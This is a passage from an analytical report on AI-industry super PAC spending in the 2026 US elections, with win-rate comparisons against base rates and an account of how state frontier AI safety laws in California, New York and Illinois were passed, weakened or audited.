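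Some state races are expensive, however. A California Senate district has nearly a million residents, more than a congressional district, and an Assembly district has about half a million. Outside groups spent $9.2 million against Briceño and for Pulido, more than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores. The $17 million from California Leads would pay for fewer than two campaigns of that size, so the committee can afford to overwhelm only a few of the many California legislators it can threaten.

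The Illinois defeats also suggest that money can make a candidate better known but not more appealing, and that a well-organised opponent may need only enough money to get a message out. Technology companies seem to have had more success in California when they supported candidates with local roots and kept their own role quiet. The Phoenix Project's *The astroturf network goes statewide* makes this argument about races in Los Angeles and adds that the industry's unpopularity did more damage in statewide contests. The group campaigns against corporate money, so it has a reason to stress concealment. But if it is right, that would help explain why KQED found that most technology-backed candidates lost in California's June primaries, while many legislative candidates won in November.

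### Why the donors' motives are hard to read

Meta's committees say publicly that they want candidates who favour AI development. When META California launched, Meta complained that state regulation could "block AI progress", according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates amid regulatory concerns*. But legislators may also vote on children's use of social media, taxes on social media companies and permits for data centres.

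California Leads is harder to interpret. It says it does not campaign for any particular issue. According to *'Woke up the sleeping giant'* (2026), it also says the companies funding it have no part in choosing candidates or shaping strategy. A person quoted in the article said the proposed tax on billionaires drew the technology industry into state politics. A donor could want to defeat the tax's supporters without caring about AI safety.

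Other donors had interests unrelated to AI, which makes the spending even harder to interpret. Airbnb, which competes with hotels, joined Meta and Google in the campaign against Briceño, a former hotel worker and labour leader. DraftKings supported the same losing candidates as Meta in Illinois because it opposed local gambling taxes. When several industries choose the same candidate, that candidate is probably friendly to business in general, and the choice is weak evidence of anything specific to AI.

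Larsen's spending is the clearest example of why sorting donors by their views on AI can mislead. He told KQED in October that California should stop building data centres until it had more AI regulation. But Grow California, which he helped fund, opposed Elward, who also wanted moratoriums. The committee may have cared more about her broader progressive politics, including on taxes and labour, than about her position on AI.

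Such mixed motives make deterrence harder. Bores and every other politician could tell that Leading the Future had attacked him over the RAISE Act. A California legislator who studies Briceño's defeat may instead conclude that being close to unions or favouring higher taxes on the rich is dangerous. They would have no particular reason to drop a frontier AI safety bill because of the defeat, unless Meta or Google lobbyists privately gave them one.

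The money may still affect AI policy by changing who sits in the legislature. Eight of California's nine technology-backed winners have never served in the legislature, according to KALW's *Tech money proves effective in state elections* (2026). Their records suggest more sympathy for data centres and lighter AI regulation, although a few have promised to support guardrails. Shaun Bowler, a political scientist at the University of California, Riverside, expects the donors to be a large influence on these members but not the only one, because "One billionaire isn't the same as 100,000 votes." The nine make up less than a tenth of the 120-member legislature, but they could decide a close vote or weaken a bill in committee.

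## The 2026 results compared

Congressional races are easier to compare than state ones, because committees report their spending on them to the FEC. On a simple count, Leading the Future did much better than Public First. Most of the difference comes from the kinds of seats each network chose.

### Final totals and win rates

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won when NDTV Profit published its count after the election. News organisations had not yet called two of the other races, including the Mississippi Senate race, where Leading the Future backed the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. Public First said it had spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Its co-founder Brad Carson had planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, according to a July CNBC report that the Office of Rep. Lieu republished.

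Those spending totals cover more than ads about candidates for Congress. AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*). Leading the Future spent about $27.4 million on primaries (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). It spent another $10 million or so on general elections and had just over $20 million left (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The other $17 million or so probably went to state races, issue ads and running costs.

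The $54 million spent and the $20 million left add up to roughly what the main super PAC had raised by the end of June. The network therefore probably raised little in the second half of the year, and it may never have received much of the $140 million it announced in April.

The AI super PACs' results can be compared with those of other single-issue groups. The Fairshake figure is the group's own, as reported in White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). The pro-Israel figure comes from The New Arab's *US midterms 2026* (2026).

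| Group | Wins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 41 to 43 of 48 | 85–90% |
| Public First | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| Fairshake (crypto) | 86 of 93 | 92% |
| Pro-Israel committees | 169 of 185 | 91% |

Leading the Future, Fairshake and the pro-Israel committees had different aims and donors but similar success rates. The most likely reason is that all three mainly supported candidates who were going to win anyway.

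### Safe seats and the base rate

Five days before the election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) compared federal spending records with independent race ratings and found that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores. The 5 per cent may have risen in the final days, but Leading the Future's general election money still went mostly to safe seats.

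A win rate therefore needs a base rate, meaning the number of wins to expect if the money had no effect. A rough version assumes that favourites always win and that each competitive race is an even contest:

**expected wins = favourites + ½ × candidates in competitive races**

The best data for this are on Fairshake. White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The formula gives 74 + 9, or 83 expected wins. Fairshake won 84, so its success rate of above 90 per cent amounts to one more win than expected by chance.

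At least five of Leading the Future's candidates were in close general elections: Darline Graham, Laurie Buckhout, Aaron Flint, Jared Moskowitz and Hyde-Smith. Another, Jesse Jackson Jr., had already lost his primary in Illinois. If the 48 candidates include all six, then 40 of the other 42 won, one lost and one was in a race that had not been called.

If those 42 candidates had been certain to win and the other six had even odds, the network would have expected 45 wins, two to four more than it had. Not all 42 were certain, since one lost. But the network would have beaten the base rate only if fewer than about 34 to 38 of its 48 candidates had been favourites, depending on the two uncalled races. Nothing in this record suggests that its money produced extra wins in November.

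The results also don't prove that the money was useless. Only one of the four candidates with a known result in a close general election won, but four even contests would produce one win or none about 31 per cent of the time. The four results were also not independent, because a national swing affected every Republican at once.

Primaries should be counted separately because a seat that is safe in November can have a difficult primary. Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of the 26 primaries held by July. But Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that AI committees usually support incumbents, who rarely lose, and the primary record may therefore show little more than the November record.

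White's tracker in *Election results* combines crypto and AI money. Committees in both industries got the primary result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, or 91 per cent, but only 72 per cent of their primary money went to the winning side, because they spent more per seat where they failed. A committee can therefore have a high win rate while losing many of its most expensive races.

### The contested losses

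The table shows four close general elections in which AI groups spent money. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Vote shares are from early counts.

| Candidate | Industry money | Money from groups that favour regulation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R), South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for her | None reported | Lost, 46.7–51.1 |
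| Laurie Buckhout (R), North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for her, in the primary | $612,000 against her | Lost, 46.8–50.1 |
| Aaron Flint (R), Montana 1st District | $590,000 for him | Reportedly over $1 million against him | Lost, 45.7–51.5 |
| Jared Moskowitz (D), Florida 25th District | About $260,000 for him | $857,000 for his opponent | Won, 51.5–46.4 |

Graham's defeat in South Carolina, which President Trump won by 18 points in 2024, was the industry's most expensive in a general election. American Mission supported her, as did Building the Future, a new super PAC that Miller and colleagues describe as closely linked to Leading the Future. Other outlets put the total at $4.1 million to $4.5 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, clearly tried to create a backlash against the money by calling her "Data Center Darline", but nobody has measured how many votes the nickname moved. Andrews's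 technology platform included protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools.

The national swing explains much of these losses. Yglesias (2026) wrote in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that the country voted a little over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. Buckhout lost by 3.3 points, Graham by 4.4 and Flint by 5.8. If the surprise was the same everywhere, it was large enough to account for all of Buckhout's losing margin and most of Graham's.

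Leading the Future had also spent its money supporting Buckhout in the Republican primary, which Buckhout won. In the general election, the reported AI money came from the other side. In Florida's 25th District, the rival networks backed opposing candidates, as they had in Manhattan, but spent far less. Public First spent about three times as much there as Leading the Future, and its candidate lost.

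The Ohio Senate race matters more for how politicians judge the threat of super PAC spending. The crypto industry helped unseat Sherrod Brown in 2024 and spent more than $64 million in 2026 to keep him from returning, but he won. White argues that Fairshake's influence in Congress depends on fear, and that lawmakers now have much less reason to be afraid. Brown won in a very good year for Democrats, though, so a cautious legislator might still worry about the next election.

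Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, did no better. It backed four Republican Senate candidates, and all four lost. It spent just over $1 million supporting Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 supporting Susan Collins in Maine and smaller sums in Iowa and Kansas. In its Kansas ad, the group openly promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit", an argument that Leading the Future usually avoided in its ads. AI groups spent only $81,000 in Kansas, too little to test whether the argument works.

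### Guardrails Alliance's attacks

Guardrails Alliance had little cash left after the New York primary, but by November it had spent at least $1.9 million on three other races. It opposed Buckhout, Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, and all three lost. It also spent $300,000 supporting Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat Gomez. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that the group spent more than $1 million against Gomez and another $1 million against Flint, but the $1 million reported by UA.News may be the total for both.

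The Democratic wave could explain the defeats of Buckhout and Flint, but not that of Gomez, a sitting Democrat. His loss is therefore the group's best claim to have changed a result, although voters may have had many reasons unrelated to AI to replace him.

The group says it will continue to oppose candidates the AI industry supports. If politicians believe this, accepting help from Leading the Future carries a risk that it did not carry in 2025. Leading the Future says it will spend again in the 2028 elections.

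### Public First's winners and losers

Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democratic Commission on AI, received more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First super PAC in her March primary. She narrowly beat Nida Allam, a progressive challenger, so the money could have decided the race. Foushee has since promised to regulate chatbots and to demand federal transparency and technical standards for generative AI.

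In Utah, Public First helped Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican who had introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Foushee and Maloy were both incumbents with some record on AI, so supporting them kept allies in Congress but did not turn opponents into supporters.

The network did worse with other Republicans. It spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary, but he then lost the general election, even though new district boundaries favoured his party. Scott Singer, Moskowitz's opponent in Florida, also lost. These defeats help explain Public First's low success rate, but they are little evidence of how voters regarded its policies.

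Public First also spent $600,000 opposing Gabe Evans, the Republican whom Manny Rutinel beat in Colorado. With Chris Larsen's contribution, that makes about $1.6 million on Rutinel's side from people and groups that favour AI regulation.

### Byron Donalds in Florida

Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, whom Florida elected governor in November. The network wanted an ally in a powerful office, but on its most important issue he ultimately came out in favour of state AI regulation that its funders opposed.

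Donalds had given some warning of this by signalling support for Ron DeSantis's proposed AI bill of rights. His case also shows a weakness in spending for access. Once the ads have run, a committee can influence the winner only by promising future help or threatening future attacks. Help means little to a politician who expects to win without it, and a threat is hard to believe from a group that has just spent $2 million praising him.

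Representative Ben McAdams of Utah, a Democrat and one of the network's largest beneficiaries, also called for federal guardrails after his victory, a position vague enough to fit Leading the Future's own platform. Neither man's public position rules out quieter influence. NDTV Profit points out that blocking or weakening a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one, so access to a few members may be enough. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the network, made a similar point, saying that regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

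### How much voters cared about AI

In an exit poll cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions. In the earlier Blue Rose Research survey, AI ranked 29th among 39 issues. Voters may have become much more concerned between the two surveys, but the questions also differed.

A voter who cares about AI will still rank it low if prices, healthcare and immigration matter more to them. The same voter could call AI a major factor, because that question does not make them choose between issues. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so a voter worried only about electricity bills could give the same answer as one worried about biological weapons.

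Some of the change was probably real. AI had risen more in importance than any other issue Blue Rose measured, and AI-enabled cyberattacks and a growing backlash against data centres followed after June. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75 per cent of respondents had fears and concerns about AI's growth. These questions measure whether people dislike or fear AI, but people who fear it may not base their vote on it.

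Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI more than the industry's money. He favours regulation, but the exit polls give politicians some reason to agree with him. The polls may also help explain why Leading the Future avoided close races. In October even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

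### Data centres and frontier safety rules

Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. NDTV Profit reports instead that 43 cities voted to restrict them. Several Democrats who won important races, including Brown, had used the issue. Carson said Graham's defeat showed that "being pro-data center can't help you", and presented the election as proof that AI safety matters to voters.

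His first claim has much more support than his second. Opponents of a data centre can object to its noise, water and electricity use, or tax breaks. A frontier AI safety bill deals with none of these, and the laws in California and New York would apply to a dangerous model wherever its developer trained it. None of the polls above included questions about safety plans, incident reports or audits.

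Candidates also treated frontier AI safety and data centre construction as separate issues. Scott Wiener and Doug Fiefia wrote frontier safety bills but did not want to stop data centre construction. Wiener's and Bores's main opponents wanted a moratorium.

Combining frontier safety with data centres also carries a political risk. Newsweek scored members of Congress on AI from one (sceptic) to five (booster). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, but scores on AI policy as a whole were much less divided by party. A Republican legislator may therefore find it easier to sponsor a frontier safety bill that stays separate from the fight over data centres.

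Catastrophic risk came up in some campaigns. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia spoke of technology leaders who "build bunkers" while warning of human extinction. He was already the favourite, so his win does not show how many voters that argument persuaded.

### The cases side by side

Of the four main legislators who wrote state AI bills, only Bores faced a large attack from an AI super PAC, and only he lost. That could worry other legislators, although he also had the best-connected opponent. In the table, "money" means reported spending by AI and technology groups or their donors unless otherwise noted.

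| Candidate and office sought | AI bill or position | Money against | Money for | Result | What the case suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, US House, New York | RAISE Act, now law | Over $8 million | About $19 million | Lost primary by 4 points | Supports deterrence, and backlash among donors; counts against replacement, since the winner also favours regulation |
| Scott Wiener, US House, California | SB 1047, vetoed; SB 53, now law | None reported | About $3.5 million | Won | Weakens deterrence, since the industry left a leading author alone |
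| Manny Rutinel, US House, Colorado | Colorado's law on AI discrimination | None reported | About $1.6 million | Won | Weakens deterrence slightly; his party's wave helped him |
| Doug Fiefia, Utah Senate | HB 286, died in the House | None reported, but Leading the Future endorsed his opponent | $10,000 from Encode | Won | Weakens deterrence through elections; the White House put pressure on the bill instead |
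| La Shawn Ford, US House, Illinois | Supported AI and crypto regulation | Nearly $2.5 million from crypto | None reported | Won | Counts against replacement |
| Meta's four candidates, Illinois House | No bill identified | None reported | About $750,000 from Meta | One of four won | Counts against replacement |
| Mark Pulido, California Assembly | No bill identified | $500,000 from casinos defending Ada Briceño | $9.2 million from several industries, including attacks on Briceño | Won | Supports replacement, but not specifically over AI |
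| Jackie Elward, California Assembly | Wanted AI moratoriums | Millions | None reported | Ahead a week after the election | Suggests backlash |
| Darline Graham, US Senate, South Carolina | No bill identified | None reported | $4.8 million | Lost | Suggests backlash over data centres |
| Byron Donalds, governor of Florida | Supports state AI regulation | None reported | Over $2 million from Leading the Future, plus ads by Public First | Won | Counts against access as a way to win agreement |

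## State AI safety bills passed, weakened and dropped during the campaign

By July 2026, California, New York and Illinois, three of the four states where Leading the Future had planned to start, had enacted frontier AI safety laws. Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, had told CIO Dive that Meta's super PAC could have an enormous effect on state AI laws. The super PACs did not stop the largest Democratic states from passing safety laws, but they may still have weakened those laws or kept legislators in other states from trying to pass their own.

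### Frontier AI bills since August 2025

The table covers the main state bills on frontier AI and independent audits. The vote on New York's amendment comes from AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The Illinois votes come from Schweikert's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) and the Daily Herald. The SB 813 vote comes from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

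| Bill and lead sponsors | Reported votes | Outcome | Main changes | Known positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California: Scott Wiener (D) | Passed both houses | Signed 29 September 2025 | Lost its audit requirement; fines cut | Anthropic for; OpenAI did not endorse it |
| RAISE Act, New York: Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes (D) | Passed both houses in June 2025; Senate passed the amendment 58–1 | Signed 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026 | Most of the text replaced with California's | Several trade groups against the original; OpenAI, Anthropic and Tech:NYC expressed support at the signing |
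| HB 286, Utah: Doug Fiefia (R) | House committee 8–0 | Died 6 March 2026 | None that satisfied its opponents | White House against |
| Bills in Nebraska and Tennessee: Republican sponsors | – | Apparently not law by July 2026 | – | Encode AI and the Secure AI Project for |
| SB 315, Illinois: Mary Edly-Allen and Daniel Didech (D) | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Rules for auditors added; audits delayed to 2028 | OpenAI and Anthropic for; three trade groups against |
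| SB 813, California: Jerry McNerney (D) | Senate 31–7 | Signed September 2026 | Committee changed who appoints members of a proposed commission | Anthropic and OpenAI for; TechNet against |
| AB 1405, California: Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (D) | Passed both houses | Signed September 2026 | – | Anthropic and OpenAI for; TechNet and other trade groups against |

The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported that a Republican introduced the Nebraska bill on 15 January 2026, days after Encode AI and the Secure AI Project registered lobbyists there. July press accounts of the Illinois law name only California and New York as its models, so the Nebraska and Tennessee bills had probably not passed by then. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, complained in its letter against SB 813 that Ohio and Connecticut were considering related bills on auditing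 or verifying AI.

SB 53, the first of these bills to become law, was also the first to lose its strongest provision. An earlier version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, with the results going to the state attorney general, according to the Assembly committee. The San Francisco Public Press (2026) reported that late amendments removed the audits, cut the fines, narrowed whistleblower protections and relaxed the reporting rules. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), and spent $200,000 lobbying on it.

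Leading the Future and Meta's California committee both launched shortly before SB 53 passed, so legislators in Sacramento knew about the money. But three other California bills from 2025, on chatbots and on AI in healthcare, also lost their audit requirements. Trade groups objected to audits in general and lobbied against them on many bills, which explains the pattern better than fear of a super PAC that had not yet named a target. Nobody outside the legislature can check who asked for the changes to SB 53. Wiener did not answer the Public Press's request for his correspondence with the industry, and officials withheld it under an exemption in California's records law.

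### What Hochul changed in the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it. She could also negotiate chapter amendments. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes these as changes that a governor agrees on with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor. The governor signs the original bill, and the legislature passes the changes afterwards. The details stay private during the negotiations.

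In December Hochul proposed replacing the entire bill with California's law, almost word for word. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) both cite people who had seen the proposal. The sponsors won some provisions back, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

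| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which companies have the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Those with revenue over $500 million | Those with revenue over $500 million |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
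| Theft of a model's weights | Always reportable | Reportable only after death or injury | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The ban on release was probably the largest loss. The original bill barred a company from releasing a model if the company's own tests showed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law requires the company to describe its tests and publish the results, but lets it release the model anyway.

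The change from spending to revenue exempts companies that build powerful models before they sell anything. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever. The start-up is thought to be training large models without revenue. Hochul's draft also dropped a clause on distillation, in which a company uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The sponsors had included the clause to cover developers like China's DeepSeek. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the final definition of a frontier model follows California's.

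The 72-hour deadline is weaker than it seems because the final law applies it only to a "critical safety incident", which normally means that harm has already happened. It originally applied to any "safety incident", including evidence of increased risk. Gounardes's office had treated the theft of a model's weights as an urgent warning in itself, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards before anyone was hurt.

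The sponsors did gain a new state office with broader powers than California's regulator. They also changed the wording on safety plans, so a developer must describe in detail how it "handles" a risk instead of how it "approaches" one. Gounardes told City & State that New York now had the strongest law in the country. The Public Press calculated that the industry-friendly provisions are about 95 per cent identical to California's text. Both claims can be true, because California's was the only comparable law in December 2025.

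### Lobbying and the super PAC in Albany

Industry lobbying against the RAISE Act began before Leading the Future existed. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts in New York worth more than $250,000 in 2025. One contract included "grassroots mobilization" through petitions and social media. From June, the group spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Its Google ads about the act appeared more than six million times. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, two technology trade groups, asked Hochul to veto the bill.

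Most voters probably supported the bill. Polls found that 84 per cent of New Yorkers did, and 73 of 79 letters to legislators backed it. Supporters also raised money for Governor Hochul. In October Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000 for her 2026 re-election campaign. She later raised money in San Francisco with help from Ron Conway, one of Leading the Future's first backers, and Julie Samuels, president of Tech:NYC, New York City's technology trade group.

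The industry's main argument was that every state should have the same rules, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). On the day she signed the bill, Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul for "reducing patchwork policy". But Lapowsky's sources said Hochul's draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked, since the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. If so, Hochul or her staff had their own reasons for wanting California's text.

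One possible reason is the super PAC. Leading the Future released its first ad against Bores more than six months before his primary, in the same week that Lapowsky reported on the draft. Hochul faced an election in November 2026 and had reason to avoid antagonizing a well-funded group. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," said one person who had read the draft. Hochul's spokesperson replied that campaign donations had no effect on the governor's decisions.

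The anonymous comment is the most direct claim that election money changed a frontier AI law, but it is one person's guess about someone else's motives. California had already made many of the same concessions before Leading the Future attacked anyone, so ordinary lobbying and a California law to copy are enough to explain most of the rewrite. The super PAC may have strengthened the lobbyists' position. Andreessen Horowitz paid for both the American Innovators Network and Leading the Future, so a governor who heard from the firm's lobbyists knew it was also funding the super PAC.

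Gounardes told the Public Press that he had "felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" and described many online ads and text messages. But he said that Governor Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that he could not persuade it otherwise.

The legislature still had some power after the governor signed the RAISE Act, because the original version would have taken effect if legislators had not passed the agreed amendment by March 2026. The sponsors, Gounardes and Bores, introduced the amendment on 8 January, and the Senate passed it with one vote against. Breaking the agreement would have made it hard for either sponsor to negotiate with the governor again.

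### Why the network accepted the law and still opposed its author

Newsday reported that Leading the Future "acceded to a modified version" of the RAISE Act but had not forgiven Bores and called his views extreme. The final text largely matched California's law, which helps explain why the group accepted it.

Bores did not treat the compromise as final. He told City & State that the deal proved California's law was "merely a first step", not the upper limit some in the industry wanted. In Congress, he could have pushed for a national law with the provisions Hochul removed. The network had also announced its campaign against him a month before she signed, and dropping it after the compromise would have made its next threat less believable.

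Bores and the industry both accepted a much weaker law, but the attack on him continued for another six months. Other legislators who expect the same treatment for sponsoring a bill have less reason to compromise.

### Illinois adds independent audits

SB 315 imposes most of the same duties as the California and New York laws, and also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own safety framework, and can see any material reasonably needed to do so. The state attorney general and the emergency management agency can obtain the full report, and the company must publish a summary. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start on 1 January 2028.

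Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could pass the audit by exactly following a poor safety framework. He told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that the next step would be for outsiders to judge the risks directly.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that New York initially passed a similar requirement, although Lapowsky's account of Hochul's cuts does not mention one. California removed the audit requirement from SB 53 in 2025, and Illinois enacted a similar provision less than a year later.

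SB 315 passed two months after Meta and Leading the Future had spent money in the Illinois primaries. Its sponsors announced it on 13 May and the House passed it on 27 May. The timing helps explain why the spending did not stop the bill, because legislators had already got through the March primaries, when a super PAC could most easily have hurt them. Meta had also lost three of its four races there, and it had not used any of its ads to warn legislators about a frontier AI bill.

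The bill passed the House 110–0, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. The size of the majority also protected legislators, because a super PAC cannot punish everyone who votes for such a bill. It could have targeted Edly-Allen or Didech as a warning to others, but no report describes an attack on either of them.

OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the bill was probably more important than the calendar or the majority. It made it difficult for opponents to argue that audits would drive AI development out of the state. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI had told a Senate committee in April that Illinois, California and New York could together create "a de facto national direction of travel".

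Other industry groups opposed the audits but failed to stop them. NetChoice (2026) called the requirement "critically flawed" and said that neither companies nor auditors could measure terms such as "meaningful human oversight". TechNet objected that no national standards for such audits existed. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network complained that Illinois was breaking a principle that all three states should follow one framework in the first year. He also said that audits would be expensive for start-ups. The law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which makes this objection weak, although he argued that growing AI companies would soon reach that figure.

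Before the final votes, the sponsors amended the bill, making some changes at Anthropic's request and others for Republicans and the state emergency agency. Senator John Curran, the Republican leader, had joked that the bill would let his next-door neighbour be an auditor. The amendments defined who could conduct audits and how to protect trade secrets, postponed the audit deadline by a year, and clarified that the law creates no civil liability.

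### California's auditing laws

SB 813 and AB 1405 do much less than the Illinois law. They set up a system for auditing AI but do not require developers to use it, so neither is strictly a frontier AI safety bill.

SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. These organisations must show expertise and independence from the companies they assess. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. The July draft of SB 813 had a new state commission write the standards, and Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* describes the final law in the same way. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, instead says the Government Operations Agency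 is in charge and mentions no commission, so legislators may have removed it late in the session.

SB 813 and AB 1405 could still matter for later bills that require AI audits. According to the Assembly committee, no such California bill had become law by July 2026. Trade groups including TechNet had argued that audits made little sense without professional standards for auditors. SB 813 and AB 1405 would supply those standards, which would answer that objection. TechNet also opposed SB 813, because California's standards might differ from those of other states.

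### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's support shows

Gizmodo called the two California laws industry-approved in a headline. Anthropic had endorsed them in August, and OpenAI announced its support hours before Newsom signed them, too late to affect any vote in the legislature. A company may endorse a bill because it helped write it, or because it expects the bill to pass and wants a good relationship with the state, and the endorsement alone doesn't reveal which.

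States can pass a bill that much of the industry opposes. TechNet and the American Innovators Network, which represent many more companies than OpenAI and Anthropic, opposed SB 315 but could not stop it. SB 53 passed without OpenAI's endorsement.

Every frontier AI law that states enacted in this period had the support of Anthropic, OpenAI or both. In New York, both companies expressed support when Hochul signed the RAISE Act, while also calling for federal legislation. AI companies heavily opposed the two strongest bills, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and the original RAISE Act, which Hochul rewrote. So far, the support of at least one leading developer seems close to a requirement for enacting such a law, though five or six bills are too few to be sure.

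The rules those developers will accept have changed quickly. In a June 2026 essay that the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of frontier models and for government power to block their release. His proposal goes further than the ban Hochul removed from the RAISE Act six months earlier, because a regulator rather than the company would decide whether a model could be released. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reported in the same month that OpenAI had begun to support stricter state measures. Anthropic might now support a bill to block unsafe releases while other developers oppose it, as happened with SB 53. No state has tried to pass such a bill since, so nobody knows whether one developer's support would be enough to pass a stronger law.

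Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania, who studies AI accountability, told Schweikert that legislators built SB 315 around what they thought "politically achievable". He was unsure whether such modest rules would lead to stronger ones or become the permanent standard. The 2026 bills give some support to the idea that modest rules will become the standard, since Utah and Illinois both started from California's law, the weaker of the two models available in 2025, and added to it. Their sponsors may have chosen it to avoid a fight with the industry, or because a governor had already signed it and companies were following it.

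### Looking for legislators who held back

At least four more state legislatures, those of Utah, Nebraska, Tennessee and Illinois, took up frontier AI bills after Leading the Future named Bores as a target in November 2025. This suggests that the attack on him did not strongly deter other legislators, though there is no reliable national count of such bills for comparison.

In September 2025, soon after the first committees launched, Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House, responded to the threat in a joint statement republished by Future Caucus. They said America would win on AI "by earning public trust, not by steamrolling statehouses". The two had just begun leading a national task force of state legislators on AI policy. Fiefia introduced HB 286 four months later.

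The clearest reports of fear among legislators concern the White House. In March 2026 Axios reported that Republicans in several states wanted to pass AI safety bills but that fear of angering the administration was discouraging them. Melissa McKay, who campaigned for HB 286 in Utah, blamed the White House memo for the bill's failure. In Ohio, Representative Thad Claggett was rewriting a bill that would deny AI systems legal personhood. He said he would ask the White House for its views, but only once his text was ready.

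Florida shows how this kind of pressure can work through a single leader. In early March, its Senate passed an AI bill of rights, which was not a frontier AI safety bill, with the support of Governor Ron DeSantis. House Speaker Daniel Perez stopped the bill by refusing to bring it to a vote, and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. Leading the Future endorsed Perez the following month, but this rewarded a position he had already taken, so it is not evidence that campaign money changed his mind.

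No state legislator quoted in press coverage of these bills admits to dropping one for fear of a super PAC, and no published survey of legislators seems to have covered the question. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Politico after the New York primary that politicians no longer seemed particularly afraid of Leading the Future, but his group wants more such bills and has an interest in making the threat look empty. Better evidence came from a person familiar with the network's strategy, who told Politico anonymously that it was unlikely to attack another candidate as it had attacked Bores. By November, it had not opposed any other author of a state AI law on that scale.

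### Bills that nobody introduced

None of this rules out deterrence, because a legislator may abandon a bill before filing it, in a private conversation with an adviser. Few politicians would later say so, since admitting it would make them look timid and show the super PAC that its threat had worked. Even when a legislator files a bill, the public may not learn who asked for changes, as the secrecy around SB 53 shows.

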